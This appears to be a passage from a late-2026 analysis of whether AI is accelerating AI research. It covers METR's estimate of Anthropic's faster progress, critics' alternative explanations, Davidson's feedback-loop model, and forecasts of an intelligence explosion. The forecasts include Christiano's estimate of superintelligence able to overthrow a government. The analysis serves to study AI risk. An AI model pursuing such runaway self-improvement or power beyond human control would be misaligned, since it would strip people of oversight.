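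METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR measured improvement using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

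METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Many specialists had expected a smaller effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

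In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's recent acceleration may have come from benefiting later than OpenAI from reasoning training, rather than from AI assistance. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistants, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. If AI assistance were the main cause, one might expect progress in the leading models to have sped up twice, but each company had sped up only once. Epoch AI also found that the earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models. It appeared on three of Epoch's four measures but not on the fourth, which allows models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools.

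This explanation fits the dates, and METR itself thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025, but METR also saw internal evidence that its critics haven't. A single change of method should bend the trend once and leave it straight afterward, whereas a feedback loop should keep making it steeper. One year of scores is not enough to distinguish the two.

Evidence from individual researchers is harder to interpret. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) objected in a May review that the survey was small and poorly framed, and that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence.

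The amount of code a company produces isn't a much better measure of research speed. METR's Thomas Kwa has argued that a large increase in Anthropic's code output may reflect a much smaller increase in the speed of its research. One explanation raised in the discussion of his post was that when code is easier to produce, a company can test more ideas, but good ideas don't become more common. Researchers may also write code for projects that previously weren't worth the effort.

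Davidson offers the clearest account of what the Anthropic findings mean for an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three links:

- *Better AI provides more research labour.* Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of improvement in AI produced a surprisingly large amount of useful labour.
- *More labour produces more research.* Anthropic sped up without faster growth in computing power, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless. It doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace.
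- *More research produces better AI.* Davidson thinks this link is a bit stronger than he had believed, since some of the recent progress seems to have come from research becoming easier.

He concludes that an explosion has become more likely but that it "could still go either way". This is a fair reading. A doubling of speed shows that AI now contributes substantially to its own improvement, but the first year might look much the same whether *p* + *q* is 0.8 or 1.2.

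### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The evidence has led some people to expect superintelligence much sooner. Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said it was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

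Much of his case rests on progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. AI research partly qualifies, because a program can calculate a model's loss. But a proof checker can finish in minutes or hours, while the largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates. Small experiments are much quicker, so it matters how often their results hold for large models.

A reader who used AI every day told Patel that he was seeing nothing of the kind, and Patel largely accepted this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has long argued that models can't automate ordinary office jobs because they lack basic learning abilities. He forecasts that AI will become good at AI research first, and that this will produce the missing abilities.

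Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the economist Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. Both said that their estimates were not very far apart and that serious preparation was necessary even at the lower figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who defended gradual takeoff in 2021, now gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

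Naam's post appeared in September, before the Anthropic and OpenAI data. His statement that there were no signs of runaway acceleration looks weaker now, at least for Anthropic. His main argument holds up better, because a feedback loop can double the pace of research and still be too weak to sustain itself.

Noah Smith, the economist who runs Noahpinion, introduced Naam's post by saying he was agnostic. He doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because AI is improving so fast that the systems of 2040 will look "godlike" with or without an explosion. This is true of where AI might end up but less so of how people should prepare, since a government with fourteen years to write rules is in a much better position than one with fourteen months.

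### One step or a series of changes?

Genewein and colleagues think the development of AI may bring a series of transformative changes, rather than the single threshold people often imagine, because AI might keep improving after it reaches human level. The improvement could come from more computing power, new paradigms, large groups of cooperating AI systems, or recursive self-improvement, and several of these could happen at once. Each advance could make possible something that no earlier system could do at any price, such as a new kind of research in medicine or materials.

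The pace of change depends on how much ability AI gains from each increase in computing power. Effective computing power has been growing about tenfold a year. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, progress is steady and people have time between one change and the next. If ability grows in proportion to computing power, it also rises about tenfold a year. Recursive self-improvement could speed up progress further. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know which will happen, and they allow that AI could level off near human ability.

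The events of 2026 fit their account fairly well. AI transformed how open problems in mathematics are solved, while most office work changed little, and no single model caused both the change in mathematics and the speed-up at Anthropic. If this continues, nobody will be able to identify the arrival of AGI as the moment when everything changed.

But whether the changes count as one step or a series depends on how far apart they are. In the earlier table's row where *p* + *q* is 1.2, the intervals shrink from four years to six months in only four stages. People who lived through the last few stages would probably remember them as a single change, though historians might count each stage separately.

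### AI research on the five tests

AI that does AI research doesn't clearly pass the new-principle test as a product, because companies mostly use the same language models they sell. The research process would pass the test if AI could carry it out from choosing a question to testing the answer. With every earlier research tool, including the computer, people had to carry out that process.

AI that does AI research has not so far produced a large jump ahead of trend. Anthropic's progress over the year put it about one year ahead of its earlier trend. After nine months, OpenAI's loss was between four and five years ahead of the very slow trend of 2022 to 2025. Both are far below the hundred years that AI Impacts requires for a large jump. AI Impacts recognises that even an intelligence explosion might never pass this test, because each step could be only slightly larger than the one before.

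Skill at writing research code is becoming less scarce. Judgment about which experiments to run with limited computing power is probably becoming more valuable, at least until AI gets better at that too.

AI research is a single, narrow field. Automated research would easily meet the test of breadth if it spread to other sciences, because it would then be a method for inventing nearly everything, as hybridisation was a method for inventing new varieties of corn. But many of those sciences depend on slower experiments than AI research does.

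AI that does AI research comes closer than any earlier technology to passing the rate-of-progress test. Steam engines, chips and motors each improved quickly for a time, but people did nearly all the work of improving them. At Anthropic, AI probably now does enough AI research to make progress noticeably faster. The speed-up has lasted about a year, covers mainly well-defined tasks, and has not yet appeared in wider economic growth, so it is too early to call it permanent.
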